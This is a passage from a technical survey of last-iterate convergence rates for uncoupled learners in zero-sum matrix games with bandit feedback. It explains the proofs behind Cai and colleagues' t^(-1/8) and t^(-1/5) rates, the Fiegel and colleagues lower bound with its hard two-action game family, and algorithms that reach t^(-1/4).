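The β in the second step caps the estimates at 1/β, but it also biases them downward by multiplying the average estimate for action i by x_i/(x_i + β). The third step makes rare actions look better, because ln x_j is very negative when x_j is small. The floor in the last step falls over time, so the permitted region expands towards the whole simplex.

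The parameters also fall over time, with η = t^(-5/8), β = t^(-3/8) and τ = t^(-1/8). In round 100 million, η is 0.00001, no estimate exceeds 1,000 and τ is still 0.1. The influence of old losses fades over about 1/(ητ) rounds, or a million at that point.

Cai and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − O(δ), the duality gap in every round t is at most of order

√d · ln^(3/2)(dt/δ) · t^(-1/8).

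Because of the logarithmic factor, this expression falls below 1, the largest possible gap, only after about 10^22 rounds with two actions, δ = 0.01 and a hidden constant of 1. The result is therefore important as the first proof that a rate exists, not for the size of the bound. The algorithm's average regret is also of order t^(-1/8) against any opponent, so its total regret may grow like t^(7/8), far above the √t in the impossibility theorem.

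### Where the exponents 1/8 and 1/6 come from

The proof follows the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the players' strategies and the equilibrium of the current regularised game. In each round, this divergence shrinks by a factor of 1 − ητ, and several errors add to it. An error of size e per round builds up to about e/(ητ) before the shrinkage balances it. Ignoring logarithms and the number of actions, the accumulated errors are:

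| Source of error | Contribution to the divergence | With the chosen parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Overshooting because of large estimates | η/τ | t^(-1/2) |
| Bias from the cap β | β/τ | t^(-1/4) |
| Random errors in the estimated loss of current play | √(η/τ) | t^(-1/4) |
| Random errors in the estimated loss of the target strategy | η/β | t^(-1/4) |
| Movement of the target as τ falls | 1/(tητ) | t^(-1/4) |

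Fluctuations in the squared estimates add one more term, smaller than the one in the first row. The last row starts from the movement of the regularised equilibrium. This movement is about 1/t per round, up to a logarithm, because τ falls by a fraction of order 1/t each round.

A divergence of K allows the strategies to differ by about √K, and the regularised equilibrium has a gap of order τ. For the gap to fall like t^(-g), τ must therefore be at most t^(-g), and each entry in the middle column must be at most t^(-2g). The second row then requires β ≤ t^(-3g), and the fourth requires η ≤ t^(-5g). These bounds make the last row at least t^(6g − 1). It must also be at most t^(-2g), so 8g ≤ 1, and this proof cannot give an exponent better than 1/8 if the parameters are powers of t.

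If only the expected gap matters, the players can set β to zero. The estimates are then unbiased and the random errors average to zero, so only the first and last rows remain. The first row requires η ≤ t^(-3g), so the last is at least t^(4g − 1), and the condition becomes g ≤ 1/6. Cai and colleagues obtain the resulting rate of t^(-1/6) with η = t^(-1/2) and τ = t^(-1/6). Ignoring constants and logarithms, an expected gap of 0.01 takes 10^12 rounds, compared with 10^16 for the high-probability bound.

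The same paper extends the algorithm to Markov games, in which the players' actions determine both the current payoff and the next state. Each player runs the matrix-game algorithm separately in every state and adds an estimate of the next state's value to the observed loss. If the expected travel time between any two states is bounded whatever the players do, the last iterate converges at a rate of t^(-1/(9+c)) for any c > 0, with constants that grow rapidly as c shrinks. Without this assumption, the players may rarely visit some states and so learn little about them. For this case, Cai and colleagues prove a rate of t^(-1/10) for a weaker notion, path convergence. Path convergence averages the gaps in the states the players visit, and computes each gap as if both players would play optimally from the next round onwards.

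### Smoothed best responses

In *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) analysed a rule for learning from observed payoffs that is closer to fictitious play than to mirror descent. Each player keeps an estimate q_i of the payoff of every action. In each round, it moves its strategy a fraction b of the way towards a smoothed best response, whose probabilities are proportional to exp(q_i/τ). It then draws an action and moves that action's estimate a fraction a of the way towards the observed payoff.

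This avoids dividing by small probabilities, so the estimate for a rare action does not jump. However, the estimate goes out of date because the player updates it only when taking that action. The strategies must therefore change slowly enough for the least-used action's estimate to stay current.

The paper's rate of 1/k after k rounds is much faster than t^(-1/8), but it measures convergence to the regularised equilibrium. The true gap can be larger by up to 2τ ln d, so a small gap requires a small τ. The probability that the proof can guarantee for every action is then tiny:

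1 / ((d − 1)e^(2/τ) + 1).

With two actions and a target gap of 0.1, the lower bound on the action probabilities is about 10^(-24), and the bound on the number of rounds contains the seventh power of its inverse. In matching pennies, the regularised equilibrium plays each action with probability 1/2, so the actual probabilities should stay far above this lower bound, but the proof must cover every game.

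In a later paper, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, removed the exponential cost by adding a little uniform exploration. The player aims at a mixture with weight τ on the uniform strategy and 1 − τ on the smoothed best response. Ignoring the number of actions, the main terms in the bound on the expected gap are now

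τ, √a/τ^(3/2) and b/(aτ²).

For a gap of ε, τ must be of order ε, which requires a to be of order ε^5 and b of order ε^8. The strategies settle in about 1/b rounds, so the players need about ε^(-8) rounds, up to logarithmic factors. This is a rate of t^(-1/8), slower than the t^(-1/6) that mirror descent achieves in expectation. The theorem uses constant step sizes tuned to ε, so it is not an anytime guarantee, although Chen and colleagues say it extends directly to decreasing steps.

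Extra exploration may not be necessary. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Polymatrix Games* (2024) proves that smoothed best responses without it reach a gap of ε in a number of rounds polynomial in 1/ε. The proof relies on a modification with smoothness properties that the earlier analysis lacked. The players also use an adaptive learning rate, which makes the updates of their payoff estimates unbiased.

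### A faster rate that does not apply to matrix games

A result for a broader class of games appears to give a faster rate. Dong, Wang and Yu (2024), in *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback*, prove a rate of T^(-1/4) in expectation for monotone games with any number of players. Their algorithm regularises with both a barrier, which keeps strategies away from the boundary, and a function p, which has less curvature than every player's cost function.

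In a matrix game, each player's cost is linear in its own strategy and so has no curvature, which means the algorithm must be modified. With the modification, Dong and colleagues obtain only T^(-1/6), the same exponent as the 2023 mirror descent algorithm. Even where the T^(-1/4) rate applies, it bounds a divergence defined by p, not the duality gap. If p has no curvature in some direction, this divergence does not measure errors in that direction. Dong and colleagues give a linear function as an example of a suitable p, and for that function the divergence is always zero.

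### A2L with estimated payoffs

The next improvement for matrix games came from A2L, the reduction in which players use the running averages of an internal algorithm as their strategies. Under bandit feedback, each player first has to estimate the payoff vector it would otherwise have observed. In their 2025 paper on A2L, Cai and colleagues have both players hold their strategies fixed for long blocks of rounds, or epochs. In epoch s, each player does the following:

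1. Compute the running average of the internal strategies and mix in the uniform strategy with weight 1/s.
2. Draw actions from this mixture for d · log(1/δ) · s^4 rounds.
3. Estimate each action's payoff by the average payoff it received in this epoch.
4. Multiply the estimated vector by s and subtract s − 1 times the previous epoch's vector.
5. Pass the result to optimistic multiplicative weights, which produces the next internal strategy.

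The fourth step multiplies estimation errors by s, so the epochs have to be long. The uniform mixing gives each action about s³ samples in epoch s (ignoring logarithms), so the error in its estimated payoff is about s^(-3/2), which becomes about s^(-1/2) after multiplication by s. In epoch 100, for example, each action gets about a million samples, so the estimates are accurate to about 0.001 and the recovered payoffs to about 0.1.

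These errors turn out to be small enough for the gap in epoch s to be of order 1/s, up to logarithms. The uniform mixing adds another 1/s. The first s epochs take about s^5/5 rounds, multiplied by d log(1/δ). After k rounds the players have therefore reached an epoch of order (k/d)^(1/5), and the gap is of order

d^(1/5) k^(-1/5).

This holds with high probability in every round. Ignoring the factor d log(1/δ) and other constants, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 100 epochs, or about 2 billion rounds.

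A simple treatment of the errors would require longer epochs. For the gap in epoch t to be of order 1/t, the internal algorithm's total regret can grow at most logarithmically. A direct bound adds the size of every error to the regret, and if the error in epoch s is s^(-1/2), the sum grows like √t. Cai and colleagues say that this first-order analysis leads to a rate of only k^(-1/7) with the best choice of parameters. Epochs of s^6 rounds produce this exponent, since the errors are then s^(-3/2) and have a finite sum. The 1/7 seems slightly pessimistic, however, because with s^5 rounds per epoch the errors are 1/s and their sum grows only logarithmically, which would give k^(-1/6) up to logarithms.

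The better analysis exploits the fact that consecutive errors partly cancel. Let Δ_s be the error in the estimated vector in epoch s. The error in the recovered vector is sΔ_s − (s − 1)Δ_{s−1}, so each sΔ_s appears twice, with opposite signs. In the regret, these errors are multiplied by the internal strategies of successive epochs, x_s and x_{s+1}. After regrouping, the contribution of epoch s is

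⟨sΔ_s, x_s − x_{s+1}⟩,

apart from one leftover term for the last epoch. An error now matters only to the extent that the internal strategy changes.

The regret bound for optimistic multiplicative weights contains a negative term for changes in strategy, −‖x_s − x_{s+1}‖²/(8η). For any numbers u and v, uv − v²/(8η) is at most 2ηu². If u is the size of sΔ_s and v is the size of the change in strategy, the negative term cancels the dependence on v and leaves at most 2η‖sΔ_s‖². The squared errors are of order 1/s and add up to about 9.8 over 10,000 epochs, whereas the unsquared errors add up to about 199. Epochs of s^4 rounds are therefore long enough.

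Cai and colleagues also tried to adapt accelerated optimistic gradient to bandit feedback, but could not get a rate faster than t^(-1/8). The proof for that method has to control a potential in every round, so estimation errors propagate. A2L only needs a bound on total regret, where errors can cancel across epochs.

The epochs require more coordination than the 2023 algorithm does. If one player changes its strategy during the other's epoch, the other's estimate mixes payoffs against two different strategies. A2L always requires the players to start together, so here they must also use the same epoch lengths, which depend on δ and on the number of actions of whichever player has more. Strongly uncoupled players, in the sense of Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Kim, would not know how many actions the opponent has.

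### Noisy gradients

Unlike exact feedback, bandit feedback is noisy and limited to one action. Noisy gradient feedback keeps the noise but removes the limit to one action. After each round, a player sees the expected payoff of every action plus mean-zero noise. If the size of the noise does not depend on the player's strategy, the payoffs of rarely played actions are no harder to estimate than those of common ones.

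Cai and colleagues report that Abe and co-authors proved a last-iterate rate of T^(-1/10) for this setting in *Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent for Learning in Games* (2024) and improved it to T^(-1/7) in 2025. Both rates are slower than the k^(-1/5) that A2L achieves with bandit feedback, although noisy gradients carry more information.

The method probably accounts for this, because A2L should do better with noisy gradients than with bandit feedback. The players would not need to explore, because each round would give them a sample for every action. With s³ rounds in epoch s, they would still get s³ samples per action, so the errors would not change. The first t epochs would then take about t^4/4 rounds instead of t^5/5, for a rate of k^(-1/4) up to logarithms. This calculation assumes that the noise averages out in the usual way, and it relies on the linearity of payoffs in matrix games.

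## The lower bound for players who see only their own payoffs

By 2025, the best proven rate for uncoupled players with bandit feedback was t^(-1/5). The only known lower bound was t^(-1/2), which already applies to a single learner choosing among noisy actions, and Cai and colleagues had asked in 2023 whether a stronger one exists. In *The Harder Path*, Fiegel and colleagues proved that no uniform rate can be faster than t^(-1/3) for the expected gap, or faster than t^(-1/4) for its root mean square. Learning is slow because a player close to its equilibrium strategy makes the opponent's actions look almost equally good, so the opponent learns little from its payoffs.

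### Two games that look alike near equilibrium

The proof uses a family of games with two actions per player. Each entry below is the probability that the row player loses 1 rather than 0 in a round.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| Row 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The number ε lies between −1/12 and 1/12. The players may know everything about the family except which ε they face.

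Suppose the column player chooses column 1 with probability 1/2 + δ. The row player's expected losses are then

- 1/2 + δ/3 − 2δε for row 1
- 1/2 − δ/3 for row 2.

At δ = 0, both rows have a loss of 1/2 for every ε. At any other δ, one of the rows has a loss below 1/2. So in every game of the family, the column player's only equilibrium strategy is to mix evenly.

In equilibrium, the row player plays row 1 with probability 1/(2 − 6ε), which is 0.588 for ε = 0.05 and 0.435 for ε = −0.05. No strategy has a small gap in both games. A row player who mixes evenly has a gap of at least 0.025 in either game, and playing the equilibrium strategy of the wrong game adds about 0.04 or 0.06 to the gap. In general, the gap is at least |ε|/2 when the row player's probability of playing row 1 is on the wrong side of 1/2.

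So only the row player has anything to learn, namely the sign of ε. Playing row 2 doesn't reveal it, because row 2's losses are the same in both games. The losses of row 1 differ between the two games by 4δ|ε|, which is zero when the column player is at equilibrium. A positive ε makes row 1 better against column 1 and worse against column 2 by the same amount, and an even mixture of columns cancels the two effects. However long the row player then plays row 1, its losses are distributed like fair coin flips in both games.

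Unlike a single learner, who can settle any doubt about an action by trying it more often, the row player only doubles its information by playing row 1 in every round instead of every second round. Otherwise, the amount of information depends on how far the column player strays from its own best strategy.

### How many rounds the row player needs

Telling apart two coins whose probabilities of heads differ by Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² tosses. If the difference varies from round to round, the squared differences add up, so the row player needs the sum of (δε)² over the rounds to be of order one.

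For ε = 0.05, if the column player always chooses column 1, then δ is 1/2, each round contributes 0.025² = 0.000625, and the row player needs about 1,600 rounds. If δ is 0.01, each round contributes 0.0005², and the row player needs about 4 million rounds.

These figures ignore constants, which favour the row player. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two possible distributions of row 1's loss is about 0.023 per observation in the first case and 0.000008 in the second, so accumulating one unit of divergence takes about 43 and 125,000 observations respectively. The column player's more accurate play still makes learning thousands of times slower.

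### The exponents

Suppose the column player's deviation δ in round t is about t^(-a). The sum of δ² over T rounds is then of order T^(1 − 2a), so the row player can detect |ε| only if it is above about T^(a − 1/2). For smaller values, the row player can't reliably avoid a gap of order |ε|. For the gap to fall like T^(-a) in all the games, T^(a − 1/2) can be no larger than T^(-a), so a is at most 1/4.

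The next table shows the conflict after a million rounds, again ignoring constants.

| Column player's deviation in round t | Sum of δ² | Smallest detectable ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 in every round | 250,000 | 0.002 |
| 0.3 in every second round | 45,000 | 0.005 |
| t^(-1/4) | 2,000 | 0.02 |
| t^(-1/3) | 300 | 0.06 |

In the last row, the column player ends within 0.01 of equilibrium, but the row player can still misjudge an ε of 0.06. With t^(-1/4), the two errors are roughly balanced, at about 0.03 and 0.02. The second row has the same deviations as the matching pennies cycle in the first section. The average iterate can converge despite this cycling. The cycling is also informative, because the column player keeps moving away from equilibrium in both directions while its average stays the same.

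This calculation assumes that the players deviate steadily. They could instead deviate rarely but by a lot, and whether that helps depends on how heavily the guarantee weights rare rounds with a large gap. Fiegel and colleagues measure the gap by its L^p norm, the p-th root of its expected p-th power. This is the expected gap when p = 1 and the root mean square when p = 2. A larger p gives more weight to rare large gaps.

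Suppose the column player deviates by 1/2 with probability π and otherwise plays its equilibrium strategy. The L^p norm of the gap is then of order π^(1/p), so a norm of t^(-a) allows π = t^(-ap). The sum of δ² over T rounds is of order T^(1 − ap), and the row player can detect values of |ε| down to T^(-(1 − ap)/2). For this to be no larger than T^(-a), a must satisfy 2a + ap ≤ 1, or

a ≤ 1/(2 + p).

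The exponent is 1/3 for p = 1 and 1/4 for p = 2. Above p = 2, rare deviations are worse than steady ones, so the calculation for steady deviations applies and the exponent remains 1/4.

A numerical example shows why p = 2 is the turning point. In the game with ε = 0, a deviation of δ causes a gap of |δ|/3. Suppose the L^p norm of this gap has to be 0.01.

| p | Information from steady deviations of 0.03 | Share of rounds in which a deviation of 1/2 is allowed | Information from those deviations |
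|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0009 | 6% | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.0009 | 0.36% | 0.0009 |
| 4 | 0.0009 | 0.0013% | 0.000003 |

Information here means the average of δ² per round. Rare deviations yield almost 17 times as much information for the same expected gap, but both kinds of deviation yield equal amounts for the same root mean square gap.

The advantage depends on the row player knowing which rounds the column player deviates in. If the column player decided this privately and independently in each round, the row player would in effect face the average strategy. With p = 1, that is a deviation of 6% × 1/2 = 0.03, which is no more informative than a steady deviation. The theorem allows the players to share a seed, a random number drawn before play, which they can use to agree on the rounds.

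### The proof with constants

The proof of Theorem 5.1 makes this reasoning rigorous for every p between 0 and 2. It compares the game with ε = 0 to the games with ε and −ε, where ε depends on the round T under consideration. It assumes that the L^p norm of the gap is at most t^(-1/(2+p)) in every round t.

1. With ε = 0, a deviation of δ causes a gap of at least |δ|/3. The column player's deviation is therefore at most three times the gap.
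2. Consider everything on which the players can base their strategies after T rounds. The divergence between its distributions in the game with ε = 0 and in either of the other games is at most 24ε² times the expected sum of δ². Only rounds in which the row player chooses row 1 contribute.
3. Since |δ| is at most 1/2 and p is at most 2, δ² is at most |δ|^p. Together with the assumption on the gap, this bounds the divergence by 432 ε² T^(2/(2+p)).
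4. Choose ε = T^(-1/(2+p)) / (24√6). The divergence is then at most 1/8. By Pinsker's inequality, no event's probability differs between the games by more than the square root of half the divergence, which is 1/4.
5. In the game with ε = 0, the row player gives row 1 a probability of either at most 1/2 or at least 1/2 in round T. One of these happens with probability at least 1/2. Whichever it is, it is a mistake in one of the other two games, and there it still happens with probability at least 1/4.

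The mistake costs at least ε/2. The L^p norm of the gap in round T is therefore at least

(4^(-1/p) / 118) · T^(-1/(2+p))

in one of the games. This is T^(-1/3)/472 for the expected gap and T^(-1/4)/236 for the root mean square. When p is above 2, the L^p norm is at least as large as the L² norm, so the bound T^(-1/4)/236 carries over. Fiegel and colleagues conjecture that no better exponent is possible for any finite p above 2.

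The average strategies of standard bandit algorithms converge faster on the same games. Fiegel and colleagues show that with EXP3-IX, a version of EXP3 that adds a small constant to the denominator of its estimates, the L^p norm of the average strategies' gap falls like t^(-1/2) for every p, up to logarithmic factors. This proves the separation between average-iterate and last-iterate convergence under bandit feedback. With exact feedback, both can reach 1/t, so their exponents do not differ.

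Even without logarithmic factors, t^(-1/4)/236 is smaller than t^(-1/2) for the first 3 billion rounds, so the proven separation appears only after a very long time. The true difference may well appear much sooner, because the proof is designed to establish the exponent and the constant is not carefully optimized. Every game in the family has two actions per player, so the theorem also does not show how the gap must grow with the number of actions.

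### Without the guarantee in every round

The proof requires the column player to stay near equilibrium throughout, because every earlier deviation helps the row player learn ε. If only the last of T rounds matters, the players can choose row 1 and column 1 in all earlier rounds. After a million rounds, the row player knows ε to within about 0.002, and both players can switch to their equilibrium strategies. In any matrix game, playing the average strategies only in round T, as in the first section, gives a gap of order T^(-1/2) in that round.

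The theorem also applies when the bound only has to hold from some fixed round T₀ onwards. The players can then deviate arbitrarily before T₀, but this adds at most a constant to the sum of δ², and that constant becomes negligible as T grows.

### Without hidden actions

If the row player also sees which column its opponent chose, it can keep separate records for row 1 against column 1 and row 1 against column 2. The probability of a loss differs between the two games by 2|ε| in each record, so the effects no longer cancel. With ε = 0.05, a loss in the first record has probability 0.617 or 0.717, even if the column player mixes perfectly. Each such observation is as informative as one with δ = 1/2 when the column is hidden.

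The row player therefore needs on the order of 1/ε² rounds, however well its opponent plays. Fiegel and colleagues point out that if players could observe each other's actions, they could estimate every entry of the matrix and reach a rate of t^(-1/2), provided they kept playing every action often enough. Hait and colleagues have since achieved this rate in general matrix games.

The theorem assumes that nobody observes the column player's sampled actions, not even the column player, which is stronger than assuming that the row player cannot see them. Fiegel and colleagues consider this reasonable because the column player already knows its optimal strategy and has nothing to learn from its own actions. But ordinary bandit algorithms, including EXP3, update on this information, so the theorem as stated does not cover them. The difference could matter, because a column player who remembers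 its actions could signal them through its later strategies.

The theorem holds even if the players share a seed, both use the row player's past actions and losses, and each knows the other's learning rule. None of this helps them determine the sign of ε if the column player stays at equilibrium.

### Without noise

The Bernoulli losses are also essential. Under exact gradient feedback, the row player would see 1/2 + δ/3 − 2δε and 1/2 − δ/3. It could calculate δ from the second and then ε from the first, so a single round with any nonzero δ would identify the game.

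The same issue arises in a setting that is called bandit feedback but has no sampling noise. In *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(-1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each player observes the exact expected payoff of the mixed strategies that both chose. If the column player keeps δ fixed at a nonzero value for two rounds, the row player can try each row once and calculate ε. Maiti and colleagues say that results for the two kinds of feedback are not directly comparable. Their rate of T^(-1/4) has the same exponent as the lower bound, but the lower bound does not show that this rate is optimal in their setting.

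### Without a uniform guarantee

No game in the family stays hard forever. With ε = 0.05, the row player needs the sum of δ² to reach about 400, again ignoring constants, which takes about 40,000 rounds if δ falls like t^(-1/4). After that, the row player can be increasingly confident of the sign of ε, and the obstacle in the proof disappears for this game.

The hard game changes with T, as in the lower bounds for exact feedback, so faster game-dependent rates remain possible. For p = 2, the proof uses an ε of about 0.0005 for a million rounds and about a third of that for a hundred times as many. For the lower bound to apply to a guarantee that holds only from some round T₀ on, T₀ has to be the same for all games. Otherwise the guarantee for the hard game at round T could start after T.

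Some faster game-dependent rates are known. Hait and colleagues report that in 2025 Ito and co-authors proved a last-iterate rate of t^(-1/2) for games with a unique equilibrium, in which neither player randomises.

The guarantee must also hold for the game with ε = 0, or at least for games very close to it. Otherwise, nothing would limit the column player's deviations in the first step of the proof.

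### From L^p norms to high probability

Later papers describe the theorem in different ways. Maiti and colleagues cite it as a lower bound of T^(-1/3), without saying that this is the exponent for the expected gap. Hait and colleagues give t^(-1/3) in expectation and t^(-1/4) with high probability. Fiegel and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on the log-barrier, cite a general limit of t^(-1/4) and don't mention L^p norms. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) describes the theorem most precisely, as a t^(-1/4) lower bound for L² convergence.

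Theorem 5.1 and its corollary contain no high-probability statement. The corollary's p = ∞ case concerns bounds that hold with certainty, and ruling those out does not rule out weaker, high-probability guarantees.

In one common case, the high-probability version follows directly from the L² bound. Suppose that a single algorithm, which does not take a failure probability α as input, satisfies the following for every α: with probability at least 1 − α, the gap in every round t is at most a constant times log(t/α) · t^(-a). Zhang's definition of an anytime guarantee likewise requires one algorithm to work for every failure probability. In round t, apply the bound with α = 1/t. The gap is then of order log(t) · t^(-a), except with probability 1/t, and in that case it is at most 1. The mean square of the gap is therefore at most of order

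log²(t) · t^(-2a) + 1/t.

If a were between 1/4 and 1/2, the root mean square would fall faster than t^(-1/4), which contradicts Theorem 5.1. A larger a would give a root mean square of order at most t^(-1/2), which contradicts the theorem too.

This conversion fails if the algorithm takes α as an input, as the 2026 log-barrier algorithm does. Such an algorithm may fail with probability α and never recover, in which case its mean squared gap does not tend to zero. There is then no contradiction with Theorem 5.1, but a small change to the theorem's proof covers this case.

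Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, the gap stays below t^(-1/4)/118 in every round of every game in the family. We can modify the algorithm so that if the column player is about to deviate from its equilibrium strategy by more than 3t^(-1/4)/118, it plays the equilibrium strategy instead, in that round and every later one. In the game with ε = 0, a deviation this large would mean that the guarantee has failed, so the rule takes effect with probability at most α. The rule ensures that the sum of δ² is always at most of order √T. The choice of ε from the original proof (with p = 2) therefore still ensures that the probability of any event differs by at most 1/4 across the games.

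In the game with ε = 0, the rule stays unused with probability at least 1 − α. So for one side of 1/2, the probability that the rule is unused and the row player is on that side in round T is at least (1 − α)/2. In the game where that side is wrong, the same event has probability at least (1 − α)/2 − 1/4. As long as the rule is unused, the modified algorithm is identical to the original, so the original algorithm makes the mistake at least as often. The mistake causes a gap above T^(-1/4)/118, which the guarantee allows with probability at most α. This requires

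(1 − α)/2 − 1/4 ≤ α,

or α ≥ 1/6. A guarantee with any smaller failure probability is impossible, so the t^(-1/4) limit does hold with high probability, under the same assumptions about what the players observe.

The argument only works if the guarantee covers all rounds at once. If it only has to hold with probability 95% in each round separately, the players can do better on these games. They use a shared seed to pick a random 5% of rounds, and play row 1 and column 1 in those. In the other rounds, the column player mixes evenly and the row player uses the equilibrium strategy for its current estimate of ε. After a million rounds, the estimate is based on about 50,000 informative observations, so the gap in an ordinary round is of order 0.004, compared with 0.03 for t^(-1/4). The gap in any given round therefore falls like t^(-1/2) with probability about 95%, but about one round in 20 is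 still bad however long the players continue.

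## Algorithms that reach the t^(-1/4) rate

The lower bound does not rule out algorithms that converge faster than t^(-1/5). In *The Harder Path*, Fiegel and colleagues also gave two algorithms that match the bound up to logarithmic factors, but one requires the players to share a random seed and the other requires them to know in advance when the game will end. Their log-barrier algorithm of April 2026 requires neither.

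### Exploring in the same rounds

In the games used to prove the lower bound, the row player learns most when the column player is far from equilibrium, and a few such rounds add little to the expected gap. The first algorithm confines all learning to such rounds. In occasional exploration rounds, the players run EXP3-IX, whose average strategies converge at a rate of t^(-1/2). In all other rounds, each player uses the average of its own strategies from the exploration rounds so far.

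The players need to explore at the same time. If only one of them explored, its copy of EXP3-IX would learn against the opponent's average instead of the opponent's copy, and the theorem about averages would no longer apply. To coordinate, they draw a single number u between 0 and 1 before play begins. Let π_t be the intended probability of exploring in round t, and let S_t = π_1 + … + π_t. Both players explore in round t if S_t + u passes a whole number in that round. Fiegel and colleagues show that this happens with probability π_t, and that the number of exploration rounds up to round t is at least S_t rounded down.

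With π_t = t^(-1/2), for example, S_t is about 2√t. Around round 1,000,000, the players explore once every 1,000 rounds, and u determines which rounds those are. Because u is random, no particular late round is likely to have a large gap, which matters because the guarantee has to hold for each round separately. A fixed timetable, such as exploring in every round whose number is a perfect square, would also make the players explore in the same rounds, but the gap could then be large in round 1,000,000 with certainty.

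The L^p norm of the gap in round t has two sources:

- With probability π_t the players explore, and the gap is at most 1. This contributes at most π_t^(1/p).
- Otherwise they play averages based on about S_t exploration rounds, which have a gap of order S_t^(-1/2).

Suppose π_t = t^(-a). Then S_t is of order t^(1-a), and the two errors are of order t^(-a/p) and t^(-(1-a)/2). More exploration raises the first and lowers the second. They are equal when a/p = (1 − a)/2, which gives a = p/(2 + p), and both are then of order

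t^(-1/(2+p)).

This matches the lower bound for every p between 0 and 2. After a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the numbers are:

| | Expected gap (p = 1) | Root mean square (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of exploring | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Exploration rounds so far | 15,000 | 2,000 |
| Error from exploring | 0.01 | 0.032 |
| Error of the averages | 0.008 | 0.022 |

The constants in the theorem are deliberately loose. With K actions in total, the bound is 17√K · 2^(1/p) · t^(-1/(2+p)) · ln(4Kt²/p). For the root mean square gap with two actions per player, the bound falls below 1 only after about 10^14 rounds.

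The algorithm is hard to recommend for actual use, as Fiegel and colleagues acknowledge. The players have to share a seed, and they have to compute an average in almost every round, which last-iterate methods were supposed to avoid. The exploitation rounds contribute nothing to learning and exist only to satisfy the guarantee. S_t also grows without limit, so in any single run the players return to exploration infinitely often, and the gap need not converge to zero even though its L^p norm does.

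### Regularised EXP3 with a known horizon

The second algorithm does without averages by regularising the game with entropy. Each player keeps a base strategy, initially uniform, and does the following in round t:

1. Raise each probability in the base strategy to the power 1 − ητ, rescale, and play the result, x.
2. Draw an action i from x, observe the loss σ and estimate all losses by importance weighting.
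3. Multiply x_i by exp(−ησ/x_i) and rescale to get the next base strategy.

The strength τ is constant, and the step size falls as η = 2/(τ(t + 1)). The estimates are unbiased because this algorithm, unlike the main 2023 one, does not cap them.

Let D_t be the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the regularised equilibrium and the base strategies. In each round, the regularisation shrinks D_t by a factor of 1 − ητ, and the noise adds at most η²K/2. The noise term is finite for the same reason as in the regret analysis of EXP3. With the chosen step size, this becomes

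D_{t+1} ≤ (1 − 2/(t+1)) D_t + 2K/(τ²(t+1)²).

If D_t is at most 2K/(τ²t), then the right-hand side is at most

(2K/τ²) · (1/t − 2/(t(t+1)) + 1/(t+1)²) ≤ 2K/(τ²(t+1)).

By induction, D_t ≤ 2K/(τ²t) in every round.

The gap in the original game now has two parts. The regularised equilibrium itself has a gap of order τ, and a divergence of 1/(τ²t) allows play to differ from that equilibrium by about 1/(τ√t). In round T the two are equal if τ is of order T^(-1/4). With this choice, Fiegel and colleagues prove that the root mean square gap in round T is at most

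3√2 · (K/T)^(1/4) · √(ln(d₁d₂)),

where d₁ and d₂ are the players' numbers of actions. With two actions each, this is about 7.1 · T^(-1/4), so a horizon of 25 million rounds guarantees a gap of 0.1. Cai and colleagues had obtained only t^(-1/6) in expectation from similar ingredients, because their τ fell during play and their players had to follow a moving equilibrium.

### The trouble before and after the horizon

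A constant τ suits only one round. Before round T, the distance from the regularised equilibrium dominates, and with τ = T^(-1/4) it is of order

1/(τ√t) = T^(1/4)/t^(1/2).

This is below 1 only after about √T rounds. After round T, play keeps approaching the regularised equilibrium, but the gap of that equilibrium remains. For T = 10^8, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Round | Guarantee with τ set for T = 10^8 | t^(-1/4) |
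|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10^6 | 0.1 | 0.032 |
| 10^8 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10^10 | 0.01 | 0.0032 |

Fiegel and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of letting τ fall like t^(-1/4) during play, but could not prove that it converges. The regularised equilibrium approaches a true equilibrium as τ falls, but sometimes too slowly when one of the players' equilibrium strategies leaves some action unused. In the error analysis of the 2023 algorithm, the movement of the target contributed about 1/(tητ) to the divergence. Here ητ is about 2/t, so that contribution does not shrink as t grows.

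Another approach uses doubling, in which each new copy of the algorithm has a longer horizon. Switching to the new copy all at once would return the players to uniform strategies, which would break an anytime guarantee. The players therefore phase in each new copy and play the old one in the rounds when they don't use the new one.

The bound on D_t determines how fast they can do this. After s rounds of its own, the new copy has a mean squared gap of about √T/s. If the players use it with probability π, it contributes π√T/s to the overall mean square. To keep this contribution constant, π should be proportional to s. Since s grows by about π per round, both grow exponentially. In the tenth block, which lasts 327,680 rounds, the players start using the new copy with a probability of about 1 in 327,680, and they use it exclusively after about 104,000 rounds.

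This gives a root mean square gap of at most 30 · (K/t)^(1/4) · √(ln(d₁d₂) · ln t) in every round. But both players must switch between copies in the same rounds, so they need a shared seed again. *The Harder Path* leaves open whether anytime guarantees are possible without this synchronisation.

### Tracking the gradient instead of the equilibrium

The log-barrier algorithm does let τ fall during play. What makes this possible is partly a different regulariser and partly a different way of measuring progress. Earlier proofs followed the distance from the current strategies to the regularised equilibrium. Fiegel and colleagues follow the size of the regularised gradient at the current strategies,

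F_τ(z) = F(z) + τ∇Ψ(z).

As before, z is the pair of strategies and F(z) is the players' gradients. Ψ is the regulariser. Without constraints, F_τ(z) is zero exactly at the regularised equilibrium, so it measures how far the players are from solving the regularised game.

The advantage appears when τ changes. In a game with tiny stakes, the regularised equilibrium may cross most of the simplex as τ falls from ten times the stakes to a tenth of them. A proof based on distance has to account for all this movement, even though it barely affects the players' payoffs. The gradient at a given point, however, changes only by the change in τ times ∇Ψ(z).

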